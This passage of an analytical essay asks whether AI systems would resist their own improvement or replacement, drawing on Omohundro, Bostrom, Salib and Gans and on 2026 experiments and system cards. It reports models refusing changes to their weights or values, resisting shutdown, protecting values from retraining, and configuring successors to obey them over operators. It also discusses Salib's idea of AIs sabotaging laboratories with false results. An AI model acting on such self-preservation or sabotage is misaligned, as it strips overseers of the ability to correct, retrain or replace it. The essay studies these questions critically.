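Copying would also change which attitudes were common. Uploads who were reluctant to be copied, or who could not bear the thought of a copy running out of money and being shut down, would become a small minority. Hanson expects the survivors to be uploads who regard a copy's end as no worse than forgetting a party where they drank too much. There would still be a limit on copying, because a line of uploads that made unprofitable copies would eventually run out of wealth. Even so, a fear that almost everyone had at first could become rare without anyone being argued out of it.

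This gives some support to Chalmers's remark that one AI that greatly valued creating better AIs might keep an intelligence explosion going while others held back. Copying alone does not make anyone more intelligent, but it would give a willing AI more workers to design its successor. But the argument requires at least one willing AI. Humans differ so much that some would almost certainly accept an upload. If most AI systems were copies of a few models, they could all be disposed to refuse, and there would then be no willing AI to copy until a developer trained one.

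## An AI that fears its own improved version

An AI could have a reason to refuse improvement that doesn't depend on human psychology. The improved version might have different goals from the present version, and it would be better at achieving them. This reason comes from the same work that leads many writers to expect AI systems to improve themselves.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will have "drives" to understand and improve themselves, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained that a more efficient algorithm improves a system's performance for the rest of its existence. But a change that subtly altered its goals would last just as long, and could make everything it did afterwards go wrong by its present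 standards. He therefore expected these systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything, and to write out their goals explicitly so that later versions had something definite to preserve.

He did not expect this caution to make an AI refuse to improve itself. In the talk he called it hopeless to try to stop self-improvement by methods such as his idea, mentioned in the first section, of giving an AI a revulsion to certain changes. He said the AI could build other agents to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer of software on top of its own code and improve that. He compared self-improvement to a force of nature and pointed out that human self-improvement was already an $8 billion industry, so human behaviour can evidently be used to argue for self-improvement as well as for restraint.

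In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes cognitive enhancement and goal preservation as instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to its final goals. Greater intelligence helps with a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of agent would seek it. Keeping its final goals also helps an agent achieve them, because it is more likely to act on them later if it still has them. Bostrom suggests that for software, keeping its goals may matter more than survival in the ordinary sense, since a program can move to another computer or make exact copies of itself.

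An agent does not always have good reason to seek more intelligence. It may not need to be clever itself if it has reliable expert advisers, and acquiring knowledge takes time and effort. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The opposite case, and the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion, is an agent with almost unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. Bostrom thinks a rational agent in that position would value cognitive enhancement very highly.

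### The pill Gandhi would refuse

The usual illustration of goal preservation is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. *Preference stability*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, explains why he would refuse it. He expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he judges that outcome by his current values, which oppose murder. The article applies the same logic to a paper-clip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paper clips. By default, it will not make itself stop wanting paper clips, because it expects that fewer would then be made.

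Gandhi needs only a goal and a forecast of what the pill would do to refuse it, not fear of death, disgust or attachment to the familiar. A machine could have both a goal and a forecast, so his refusal passes the first section's test for whether a human reason also applies to AI. But Gandhi is refusing a change to his values. If the pill made him a better organiser and left his values alone, by the same reasoning he should take it.

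People guard their values less strictly than this. Bostrom suggests that we often let them drift because we don't know exactly what they are. We sometimes change them knowingly. A woman who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. She may already want to become someone who loves in that way, or she may want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept the change in her values that comes with them. People's goals can also conflict, which gives them a reason to alter some.

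Even Bostrom's model agent would occasionally change its goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. Omohundro gives a harsher example, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an AI deters attackers by making itself value revenge even at its own expense. In both cases, the AI's existing goals favour the change.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs "will use their current preferences to guide their future preferences". Suppose an AI wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall and also makes overconfident predictions about biology experiments. It will correct the overconfidence, because such errors get in the way of almost any goal. A human might also see the desire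 for giant cheesecakes as a defect, but the AI will keep it, because wanting the cheesecakes is an effective way of getting them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's values to develop messily. A person who takes a route only to reach the grocery shop may, after a hundred trips, miss that route when she moves to another city. They expect AI systems to have complications of their own, and think small differences in an AI's early thoughts could lead it to very different values. This makes an AI's wish to preserve its goals a less dependable restraint on self-improvement. An AI that has not settled what it wants has no exact standard for judging a successor, and might approve a series of changes whose end result it would have rejected at the start.

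### A successor that learns the wrong goal

Salib, a law professor, used goal preservation to argue that AI systems would hold back from improving themselves. He posted a short version in 2023, and Lawfare, a legal and security publication, ran the full paper in May 2024. The paper concerns *alignment*, which means making a system pursue the goals that its maker, human or AI, intends. People who worry about advanced AI commonly argue that alignment is hard, that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to seek resources and resist being switched off. Salib accepts these claims and observes that none of them depends on the maker being human.

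His main example is an AI that makes paper clips. To make more clips, it builds a more capable AI and directs it to collect the world's steel. The new AI begins dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and destroys its maker when the maker tries to disable it.

Giving the successor the maker's own goal may not prevent conflict between them. Copying a goal looks easier for an AI than for a human, because an AI may be able to read and copy its objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour during training. But if that function counts only the paper clips an AI makes itself, the successor's copy will count only the successor's paper clips. The two will then compete for metal, and the successor will be the stronger competitor. The maker could avoid this by having both systems work towards a single shared score, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate system.

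Even then, Salib argues, the successor may learn a different goal. Suppose the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal into paper clips and came to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same score, finds that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher because it makes more paper clips, but the first AI never cared about the score, and it now has a powerful rival that wants the metal for casting. By its own standards, the first AI would have done better not to build the successor.

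Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an experiment with an AI that used keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening them. In training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were worthless. Humans are a more familiar example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution has not changed that.

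Salib expects capable AI systems to misgeneralise by default. In training, many possible goals correlate with the intended one, and an AI may start pursuing any of them. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. For example, it is easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food than about how many descendants one will have.

The maker cannot copy its learned goal instead, because nobody knows how to find that goal among the billions of numbers in a neural network. If Anyone Builds It likewise says that today's AI systems can understand their own weights no better than people can understand their own neurons, but predicts that this will change as AI becomes more capable.

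Salib's example shows that copying the objective does not guarantee that a successor will share the original AI's learned goal. How much this should worry an AI depends on how narrow that goal is. An AI that valued paper clips regardless of how they were made would welcome a successor that cast them, and one that valued many things might accept a successor that shared most of those values.

### Three abilities and a predicted plateau

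An AI can act on this worry only if it recognises the danger. Salib therefore considers the order in which AI systems might acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version.

| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk recognition, alignment | improves until it sees the risk, then pauses to solve alignment | moderate |
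| Improvement, alignment, risk recognition | improves as far as it can without pausing | high |
| Risk recognition, improvement, alignment | waits until it can both improve and align | low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, improvement | waits until it can both improve and align | low |
| Alignment, risk recognition, improvement | improves as far as it can as soon as it is able | high |
| Alignment, improvement, risk recognition | improves as far as it can as soon as it is able | high |

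Salib expects AI to acquire the easier abilities first, and he thinks the easiest is recognising the risk. To do that, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that understanding as well as expertise in machine learning. Alignment is probably harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. Humans have followed this pattern. Most can understand the argument for AI risk, a small number can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

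He therefore thinks AI systems will most likely recognise the risk, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to align their successors. So he predicts progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide. People and machines would then face an alignment problem of about the same difficulty, and people might solve it first.

Salib argues that most of the dangerous orders in which AI systems could gain these abilities are likely only in worlds that are safer for other reasons. If AI systems learned to solve alignment before they learned to improve themselves, alignment would probably be the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. If AI systems learned alignment before they recognised any risk, alignment would have to be easy enough to arise without anyone aiming for it.

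Salib makes an exception for narrow tools. In the shorter version of his argument, he writes that an AI built only for AI research might do that research superbly without any awareness of its own goals, as a chess engine plays chess. He does not count this as self-improvement, because humans would be directing it, but he calls it extremely dangerous. An intelligence explosion could start this way even if his argument about self-aware agents is correct.

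The prediction also assumes that an AI that recognises the risk will act on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could easily explain why one AI should be wary of building another. But a model can explain an argument without having goals to protect, and many people who understand the argument keep building more capable AI. Anthropic's figures from the first section also show no sign of a plateau yet. Salib could reply that today's systems are not yet the kind of agents he has in mind, which have lasting goals of their own.

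### Gans's earlier model

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a related conclusion by a different route. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a "jungle" economy in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and the AI starts at 0. Let f(s) be the resources of people with strength s, and c(y) the cost to the AI of reaching strength y. At that strength, it will have:

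∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The first term is everything that people weaker than the AI own. If each further bit of strength brings in more than it costs, so that f(s) > c′(s) at every level, the AI will keep strengthening itself until it is stronger than everyone and has taken everything they own.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that increasing its power requires an AI that specialises in power. If a paper-clip AI switched on a power AI, the power AI would become stronger and take the paper-clip AI's resources for its own purposes. The paper-clip AI would end up making no paper clips, so it leaves the power AI off. But it will switch on a research AI, because a research AI does not accumulate power and the paper-clip AI can withhold resources from it.

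Gans's AI therefore refuses to create a more powerful system but keeps improving its technology. His result is somewhat reassuring about whether an AI would seize the world's resources, but much less reassuring about whether AI would keep getting more intelligent.

The result also depends on improvement requiring a separate AI. Gans writes that an integrated system able to gain power while remaining committed to its original goal would seize everything after all, but he says his paper cannot settle whether such a commitment is possible. Salib finds it highly debatable that improvement requires a separate AI and that an AI could not solve alignment, and says his own argument relies on neither assumption. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans concludes that the greater risk is a human who gives an AI the goal of acquiring power.

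### When an upgrade is worth the risk

Salib gives no figures for how safe an upgrade would have to be, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose an AI values staying as it is at 1, a more capable successor that shares its goals at 3, and a hostile successor at −5. Let *p* be the probability that the successor shares the AI's goals. The expected value of upgrading is 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, which exceeds 1 only if *p* is more than 75%. The threshold depends on the assumed values, and it is high here because the AI risks losing 6 to gain 2.

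Now suppose the AI can test the successor, and the tests detect 90% of failures in time to undo them and restore the value of 1. The average value of a failed upgrade then rises from −5 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5), or 0.4. The expected value of upgrading is 3*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 if *p* is more than about 23%.

Rivals also lower the threshold. If they are advancing, an AI that doesn't upgrade may fall behind, and staying as it is might be worth only 0.2. Without tests, upgrading is then the better choice if 8*p* − 5 is more than 0.2, which requires a fidelity above 65%.

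| Situation | Upgrading pays if fidelity exceeds |
|---|---|
| No tests | 75% |
| Tests catch and undo half of failures | 60% |
| Tests catch and undo 90% of failures | 23% |
| Rivals advance, no tests | 65% |
| Rivals advance, tests catch and undo 90% of failures | 16% |
| Tests catch and undo 90% of failures, but a hostile successor is worth −50 | 72% |

With these numbers, good tests matter much more than rivals do. But the last row shows that even good tests provide limited protection if the failures they miss are disastrous.

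Whether an AI would upgrade itself also depends on its goal. For a pure paper-clip maximiser, the worst possible outcome is no paper clips, which it would value at 0. If staying as it is were worth 1 and a faithful successor 100, it would upgrade whenever the chance of a faithful successor was above 1%. This complicates Salib's argument, because an AI as single-minded as the one in his example might be among the most willing to gamble. An AI that also cared about avoiding bad outcomes would have more to lose by upgrading.

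However, the calculation compares upgrading only with never upgrading. At a fidelity of 80%, upgrading is worth 1.4, compared with 1 for never upgrading. But if a year's research would raise the fidelity to 99%, upgrading then would be worth 2.92, and a patient AI would wait. Salib's argument is more convincing as a case for such a delay than for permanent refusal, and he presents it as a pause until alignment is solved.

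### Upgrades that leave goals alone

Several readers of Salib's shorter version objected that an AI could improve a great deal without changing its goals. One said that if he were an upload, he would happily accept faster processors and more memory, and could probably improve a lot by adding a calculator or a search engine. He thought these safe improvements might then make him clever enough to prove that deeper ones were safe. Another reader suggested that an AI could come to understand the world better, run more copies of itself, or train narrow AIs to act as its "fingers", and expected such methods to take it well above human level.

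Salib replies that even these changes carry risks. If an AI has learned to maximise the amount of metal that it personally bends, any copy it makes of itself would be a competitor. He thinks such goals would be common, because training has to reward an AI for what it does rather than for what happens anywhere in the world. To improve its hardware, an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice and stop. A very large increase in speed might also change an AI's priorities, as it might change those of an uploaded human mind.

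A reader proposed that the AI could get around the copying problem by deleting each copy after a short time or a single task and forbidding copies from copying themselves. The copies would then not have time to drift far from the AI's goals. Some risk would remain, but an AI under pressure from competitors might consider this safe enough.

When pressed, Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk. He suggested that "self-improvement" in his argument should mean changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways, and said the safer methods seemed less likely to transform a model's abilities. This is a large concession, because if his argument covers only changes that endanger an AI's goals, an intelligence explosion could still come from better chips, tools and data. Whether those would be enough depends on how AI progress works, not on goal preservation.

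### Testing, rollback and small steps

Another reader suggested that an AI could change itself gradually, check each change, and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that a version whose goals had changed "would not want to revert to the original", because it would want to protect its new goals. An AI might detect a shift in its goals just before it happened, but he doubted it could do so without a reliable way to read goals from a network's internal workings.

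His reply is strongest against an AI that overwrites itself and leaves the new version in charge. An AI that kept its original version running could test the successor on an isolated computer, and the original would then decide whether to delete it. But a capable successor might recognise the test and behave well until its release. The greater the gain in ability, the harder it may be for the original to catch this. In the invented example, the threshold would rise from 23% to 60% if tests caught 50% of failures instead of 90%.

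An AI could make testing easier by keeping each improvement small. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that human-level AI systems might start by building a slightly more capable successor they can still trust. That successor would have a better chance of aligning the next one. The essay also argues that such systems could do more alignment research in a few months than the whole field has so far, so even if Salib were right about the pause, it could be short.

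But errors can accumulate over many upgrades. If each upgrade has an independent 95% chance of preserving the previous version's goals, the original goals have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten upgrades. Raising that to 75% would require each upgrade to have about a 97% chance of preserving them. The gradual replacement of Dave's brain that Chalmers describes has the same weakness. An AI could reduce the problem by comparing each new version with the original instead of only with the previous version.

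If an AI did solve alignment, concern for its goals would give it no reason to avoid improving itself. Salib accepts this and notes that such an AI might even be glad to be replaced by a successor perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

### AIs with no stake, and rivals that do not wait

Some AI systems might have no goals for a successor to threaten. Bostrom's argument concerns agents whose final goals extend into the future. An AI that cared only about completing today's assignment would not mind what a successor did next year. If the assignment were to design a better AI, the system would do it. Salib's argument does not apply to a system like this, and a developer who wanted help with AI research would have a strong reason to build one.

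Reluctant AI systems would also have to deal with rivals, because a few willing systems could matter more than many that refused, as in Hanson's argument about uploads. Salib recognises that humans keep developing AI partly because each company or country expects others to continue, but he argues that AI systems might cooperate better. They might prove their intentions by showing each other their code, but only if they could understand it. Exact copies could predict one another's choices. At first, very few AI systems, perhaps only one, would be able to improve themselves, and a single system would have no others to coordinate with.

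People could still build more capable systems themselves. Salib suggests that AI systems might try to stop them by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or producing false results to mislead researchers. The AI systems would have another motive, because people would probably stop running old models once they had better ones.

Sabotaging laboratories to prevent superintelligence would be a disturbing form of restraint. An AI that did this would already be out of human control, even if it was right about the danger. It would also have to keep succeeding against dozens of laboratories, many in different countries. One of Salib's readers doubted that the situation would be stable and asked what would happen afterwards.

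The threat of replacement could also make an AI more willing to upgrade. If it expected people to replace it with a system that did not share its goals, staying as it was would be worth little, and it might prefer to risk creating its own successor. In the example without tests, if staying were worth −2 because the AI expected people to replace it, it would upgrade at any fidelity above 37.5%.

For most AI systems, the developer decides when to retrain the model, what to reward and when to replace it. The model's reluctance would therefore matter only if the model could refuse the work, do it badly or resist the training.

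## Language models asked to accept a change to themselves

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) described to each of five models a change to its own deployment, stated that the change required the model's approval, and recorded whether the model approved. The models' power to refuse was only nominal.

Hao and Ho were mainly interested in the word "I". When a patient refuses an operation because "I might not survive", it is fairly clear who would be lost. A language model's "I" could refer to its weights, to the process now running or to the whole series of models it belongs to. Deleting a file of weights may destroy the model in the first sense but leave the series almost untouched. A model's *self-conception* is what it has learned in training to say that "I" refers to. Hao and Ho tried to change only the self-conception and see whether the refusals changed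 too.

### Teaching a model what "I" means

They started from five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it. From each they made five versions.

| Version | What "I" refers to | When "I" ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the exact set of learned numbers | when no copy of those numbers exists |
| Instance | the process now running, with its current context | when the process ends, even if someone replays the context |
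| Family | the whole series of related models | when the series has no members left |
| Goal | the outcome the model is working towards | when no system pursues that outcome |
| Preference | the model's stable dispositions | when nothing has those dispositions |

Each version was trained on 1,200 short exchanges in which a user asks about the model's identity and the model answers according to the table. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, and used another AI model to check every exchange. The exchanges therefore taught a Weights version that it ends when its numbers no longer exist, but not that this would be bad.

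In the modification scenarios, each model reads that it is checking records for a service and that someone proposes to end one feature of its deployment. The proposal might replace its weights and delete every copy of the old ones, or give it a different objective. The old and new arrangements meet the team's requirements equally well, and the operator leaves the decision to the model. Hao and Ho put each proposal to each version 64 times, because a model's answers vary, and swapped the order of the two options in half of the trials. An AI judge classified the answers, and it agreed with one researcher's hand labels on 97% of a sample.

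Hao and Ho report that every version was more likely than the untrained model to refuse the change that would end its own "I", by 45 percentage points for Weights, 52 for Instance, 27 for Family, 8 for Goal and 24 for Preference. But these increases do not match the model-by-model rates in their appendix, which average as follows across the five models.

| Proposed change | Refusals by the version that identifies with it | Refusals by untrained models | Refusals by the other four versions | Reported rise (points) |
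|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights | 71% | 53% | 24% | 45 |
| End the running process | 62% | 29% | 7% | 52 |
| Retire the model series | 82% | 39% | 58% | 27 |
| Replace the objective | 69% | 69% | 62% | 8 |
| Replace the preferences | 91% | 97% | 67% | 24 |

The reported rises probably measure the gap between each version and the other four, since they are close to it in size. Training made the Weights, Instance and Family versions more protective of what they identified with than the untrained models were, but it had no such effect on the Goal and Preference versions.

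Resistance to other changes fell in 14 of the 20 combinations of a version with a feature it did not identify with. The Family version, for example, refused new preferences only 41% of the time. Hao and Ho conclude that a self-conception redirects a model's resistance without raising it overall, and the appendix supports this conclusion.

The models that Hao and Ho had not yet trained are more interesting for AI restraint. They refused to have their preferences replaced in 97% of the answers that reached a decision, although nobody had taught them that they were their preferences. These refusals look like goal preservation, but the developers had already trained the models as assistants. Also, gpt-oss reached a decision in only 12 of its 64 answers about preferences, and it usually declined to discuss its own deployment.

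The proposals also offered nothing in return. A careful employee might well refuse to approve a pointless change to a working service, particularly one that destroyed the only backup. Radical enhancement differs because the person gives something up to gain something else. Someone who would never take a pill that rearranged her personality for no benefit might still take one that rearranged it slightly and doubled her memory. Hao and Ho's scenarios cannot show what a model would accept in exchange for greater ability.

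In a second test, the retention scenario, the model chooses what to carry over to a new deployment while the old one keeps running. It ranks three of six packages, and approved replacements fill the other places. The Weights versions put their exact weights first in 90% of answers, compared with 5% for the untrained models. The Instance versions put their conversation history and memories first in 57%, up from 22%, and the Goal versions put their objective first in 77%, up from 59%.

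The Family versions hardly ever chose an archive of earlier models. When Hao and Ho reworded this option to cover the whole series, including planned successors, the Family versions put it first in 63% of answers, compared with 8% for the untrained models. The Preference versions ranked preferences first just 5% of the time, perhaps because the option mentioned only "presentation preferences", which sounds more like formatting than character.

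### Copies, replacements and successors

Hao and Ho next told each model that an identical deployment was running elsewhere. They asked whether the other deployment was the same individual, whether it could take over while the current one was shut down and its weights deleted, and whether to create another copy that nobody needed.

| Version | Calls the identical deployment itself | Accepts replacement by it | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an unneeded copy of itself |
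|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The Weights versions usually refused to let anyone delete their weights, but usually agreed if the same weights would continue on another machine. Hao and Ho relate this to Parfit's view that continuity matters more than identity, and the models reached something like that view from a definition alone. The Instance versions had learned that no copy could be them and refused almost every replacement.

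Hao and Ho consider the copying result the most important for alignment, because nobody had given the models any goal that copies would serve. The average combines very different results, though. Untrained Gemma approved a copy of itself 69% of the time, and its trained versions did so at most 12% of the time. The other four models rarely or never approved before training and did so much more often afterwards. The trained versions also became more willing to copy an unrelated system, so part of the rise was a general readiness to approve copies.

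In the final experiment, the model reads that it has built a substantially more capable successor, which does not yet have an objective, preferences or a clear self-conception. The old model will retire, leaving a backup, and must decide whether to train the successor to see itself as the old model's continuation, as a separate individual that obeys the operator, or as a separate individual that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's.

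Untrained models chose to obey the operator 96% of the time. The Weights and Instance versions did so about 85% of the time, which makes sense because a newly trained successor would have different weights and run as a different process. But the Family version chose to make the successor its continuation in 48% of answers and to keep authority over it in another 8%. Those figures were 44% and 10% for the Goal version, and 43% and 17% for the Preference version.

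Hao and Ho describe these models as reproducing themselves "against the operator's instruction". In the scenario, though, the operator asks for a successor, leaves its configuration to the model, and gives no such instruction. A successor that regards itself as a continuation might also obey the operator. Answers that put the old model's instructions first are a clearer warning sign, but they were much less common.

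In another form of the task, the model could increase the share of one self-conception in the successor's training material. It chose its own in 67% to 88% of answers, depending on the version. The Instance versions also favored their own, although by their definition of themselves no successor could be them.

Hao and Ho tested whether the models were spreading a belief or continuing themselves. The successor could keep the old model's objective or receive a different one, and in either case it could be trained to identify with that objective or not. The Goal versions kept their own objective 98% of the time, and the Family and Preference versions kept their series and their preferences nearly as consistently. Hao and Ho infer that the models used identity training as a means of continuing themselves.

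A simpler explanation is that the models may favour leaving settings as they are, which would be a form of status quo bias. The untrained models kept their preferences 98% of the time too. When three of the models configured a successor for an unrelated deployment, the Goal versions kept that deployment's objective in 83% to 100% of answers, even though that objective was not their own.

These results are compatible with Salib's argument that an AI would hesitate to build a successor whose goals it could not control. In this scenario, the old model has no option to leave the successor unbuilt, because the successor already exists. It also accepts whatever goals the old model gives it, so the danger that Salib thinks would cause restraint is absent.

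Every answer was a choice in an imaginary situation, made in a single reply by a model with no tools and no access to its own weights. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and did not test whether its self-conception would survive further training. Their experiment is good evidence that a few pages of definitions can change what a model says it would accept, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do.

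### Models that claim to be conscious

In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and colleagues changed what models claim about themselves, rather than what "I" refers to, by training them on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a desire for autonomy and lasting memory, and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, though none of these attitudes appeared explicitly in the training text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. The change was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models.

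A plausible explanation is that the models already associated these ideas. In the books and conversations models learn from, beings that describe themselves as conscious usually want to go on living and dislike surveillance. Training a model to say it is conscious could therefore lead it to express these preferences too. The same association might explain why Hao and Ho's models treated the end of "I" as something to refuse, although it was never described as bad in their training text.

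### Attitudes reported by a developer

Evidence about the attitudes of commercial models comes mainly from Anthropic, which interviews its Claude models before release. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues reported that a model had acted to protect its values from retraining.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement in fictional tests, especially when the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down when the test left it no ethical option. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, was broadly neutral when Anthropic interviewed it about its actual retirement. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly to make replacement less threatening.

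The 2026 evidence is milder. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes tests of the model, Anthropic had another Claude model interview it about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation. Mythos Preview rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43% of answers, mildly positive in 34% and neutral in 21%. It was consistently negative about having no input into its own training and about possible changes to its values. In manual interviews it also expressed concern that faults in its training environments might alter its values, a form of value drift.

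Mythos Preview's objection to replacement seems to depend on what happens to its weights. *Model Welfare*, an outside summary of the same card, reports that the model considered retirement acceptable if Anthropic archived its weights instead of deleting them. In an interview with the research organisation Eleos AI, the model said its identity lay in a "pattern of values". The two answers can be consistent, because archived weights also preserve the values.

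Anthropic also tested how much these attitudes mattered to the model by asking it to choose between a change it had requested and another benefit. It chose the change over saving a user a few hours of work 83% of the time, but over preventing a minor harm only 12% of the time. The 83% figure fell to 59% when the question did not mention Anthropic's model welfare team. The preferences are weak, and they shift with the question's wording, as human attitudes to enhancement pills do.

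Later Claude models have asked to be consulted more than to be protected. The commentary *Fable and Mythos model welfare* reports that Mythos 5 wanted some input into its training and was concerned about researchers directly adjusting its internal workings, except for safety or research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave higher priority than earlier ones did to being consulted about its successor and having its notes on training considered. Neither request amounts to a refusal, since someone who asks to be consulted about a replacement has largely accepted that there will be one.

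It is unclear how far to believe any of this. Mythos Preview warned in 83% of its interviews that training might have made its reports unreliable, and Opus 5 raised the same concern more often than any other. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that another Claude model responds to questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it on how to respond.

### Where the reluctance comes from

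A model might be reluctant to change for any of three reasons, each of which leads to different predictions. It might have learned the reluctance from the writing of people, who are reluctant to change themselves. Its developer might have trained it to play a character with settled values. Or it might have goals and conclude that a change would endanger them, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect of a capable AI.

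| Source of reluctance | Where it should appear | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | in models that have only learned to predict text, before anyone trains them as assistants | removing passages about death, shutdown and lost identity from that text |
| Character training | mostly after that training, with differences between developers | rewriting the description of the character |
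| Reasoning about goals | wherever a change threatens the model's goals | good evidence that the changed model would pursue the same goals |

The most direct test would be to put the same proposals to one model at successive stages of its training. Ethan Perez and colleagues compared models in this way in 2022 for claims of consciousness. *The state of AI consciousness research* reports that models strongly endorsed such claims after training on human feedback, and that models without this training showed the same tendency more weakly. That suggests models learned to make such claims from human text and later training strengthened the tendency. It is unknown whether the same is true of reluctance to change, and developers now train their models quite differently.

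There is good evidence that character training affects how models talk about themselves. When Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's expressions of uncertainty about its experience back to the training data, it often found material written to shape the model's character. Claude models also began to rate their situation much more favourably when Anthropic made its constitution, the document describing Claude's intended character, a large part of their training, though Anthropic does not claim to have shown that this caused the change.

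Training can suppress attitudes too. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that most of the commercial models first tried refused introspective questions up to 80–100% of the time, and attributes this to their developers' training. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid them to pursue self-preservation as an end in itself. If a model trained on those rules calmly accepted deletion, that would be no better evidence of its attitudes than another model's protest would be of that model's.

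However, developers do not plan every preference. Anthropic says it did not directly train Mythos Preview to want the changes it asked for. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 language models chose between tasks and then performed the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious work, among other things, and the researchers could not explain many of the preferences by training objectives. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These preferences were about tasks, but an attitude to being changed could arise just as accidentally.

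The evidence that this reluctance comes from reasoning about goals is mixed. Claude Opus 4's stronger objection to a successor with different values fits Bostrom's argument, but it also fits imitation of AI characters in fiction. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found less bias when models reasoned more, whereas reluctance that came from careful reasoning should usually increase with more of it. A model set to reason at length showed almost half the bias of the same model on a low setting, and removing reasoning from one model raised its bias from 41.6% to 85.6%. However, some models recognised that they were being tested when they reasoned for longer, so they may have adjusted their answers to suit the testers.

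A better experiment would use cases in which human feeling and goal preservation lead to opposite answers. Researchers could offer a model a replacement that shared none of its weights or memories but was certain to pursue its goals more effectively. A model imitating human fear of death should hesitate, and one reasoning from its goals should accept. They could also propose a small edit that removed one of the model's values but left its memories and manner of speaking intact. The imitating model might not mind, while the goal-reasoning model should refuse. Varying how much more capable the replacement was would also test whether a model would give up some of its present self for a large gain in ability, which Hao and Ho's scenarios left out.

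If models learn their reluctance from human text, the comparison with people will be apt for a different reason. Human refusals would predict a model's refusals because they helped cause them, even if the model doesn't face the same threat. A model might object to shutdown by calling it death, for example, even though its weights were safely archived.

But a model that learned fear from human text would also have learned from people who write about wanting to be cleverer and live longer, and from science fiction, which has plenty of characters like Hanson's willing uploads. The model's attitude could depend on the character it was playing. It could also change with the wording of the request, as people's attitudes did in Riis and colleagues' tagline experiment.

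Inherited reluctance might also be easy to remove. In Hao and Ho's experiment, 1,200 short exchanges about belonging to a family of models cut refusals of new preferences from 97% to 41%, although none of the exchanges included a statement that such changes were acceptable. A developer deliberately trying to make a model accept changes could presumably reduce refusals further. Reluctance based on goals might be harder to train away, because those goals would also give the AI a reason to resist the training.

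## Language models given the means to change themselves

Hao and Ho asked models to approve changes but did not carry them out. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts and let each decide when to stop. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. Rewriting it is a mild form of self-modification because the model's weights stay the same.

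Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, held test conversations with a copy of itself running under the draft, and wrote down what it found. It could then discard the draft, adopt it as the next version, or end the run by declaring that further changes would not help. Runs normally ended at version 20 if the model had not stopped by then.

Each model ran three times under each of three instructions, for 54 runs in all. In "freedom" runs, the models had no goal and could use the tools however they liked. In "happiness" runs, they had to create a happier version of themselves. In "improvement" runs, they had to create a better version and decide for themselves what "better" meant. All three instructions said that stopping was acceptable.

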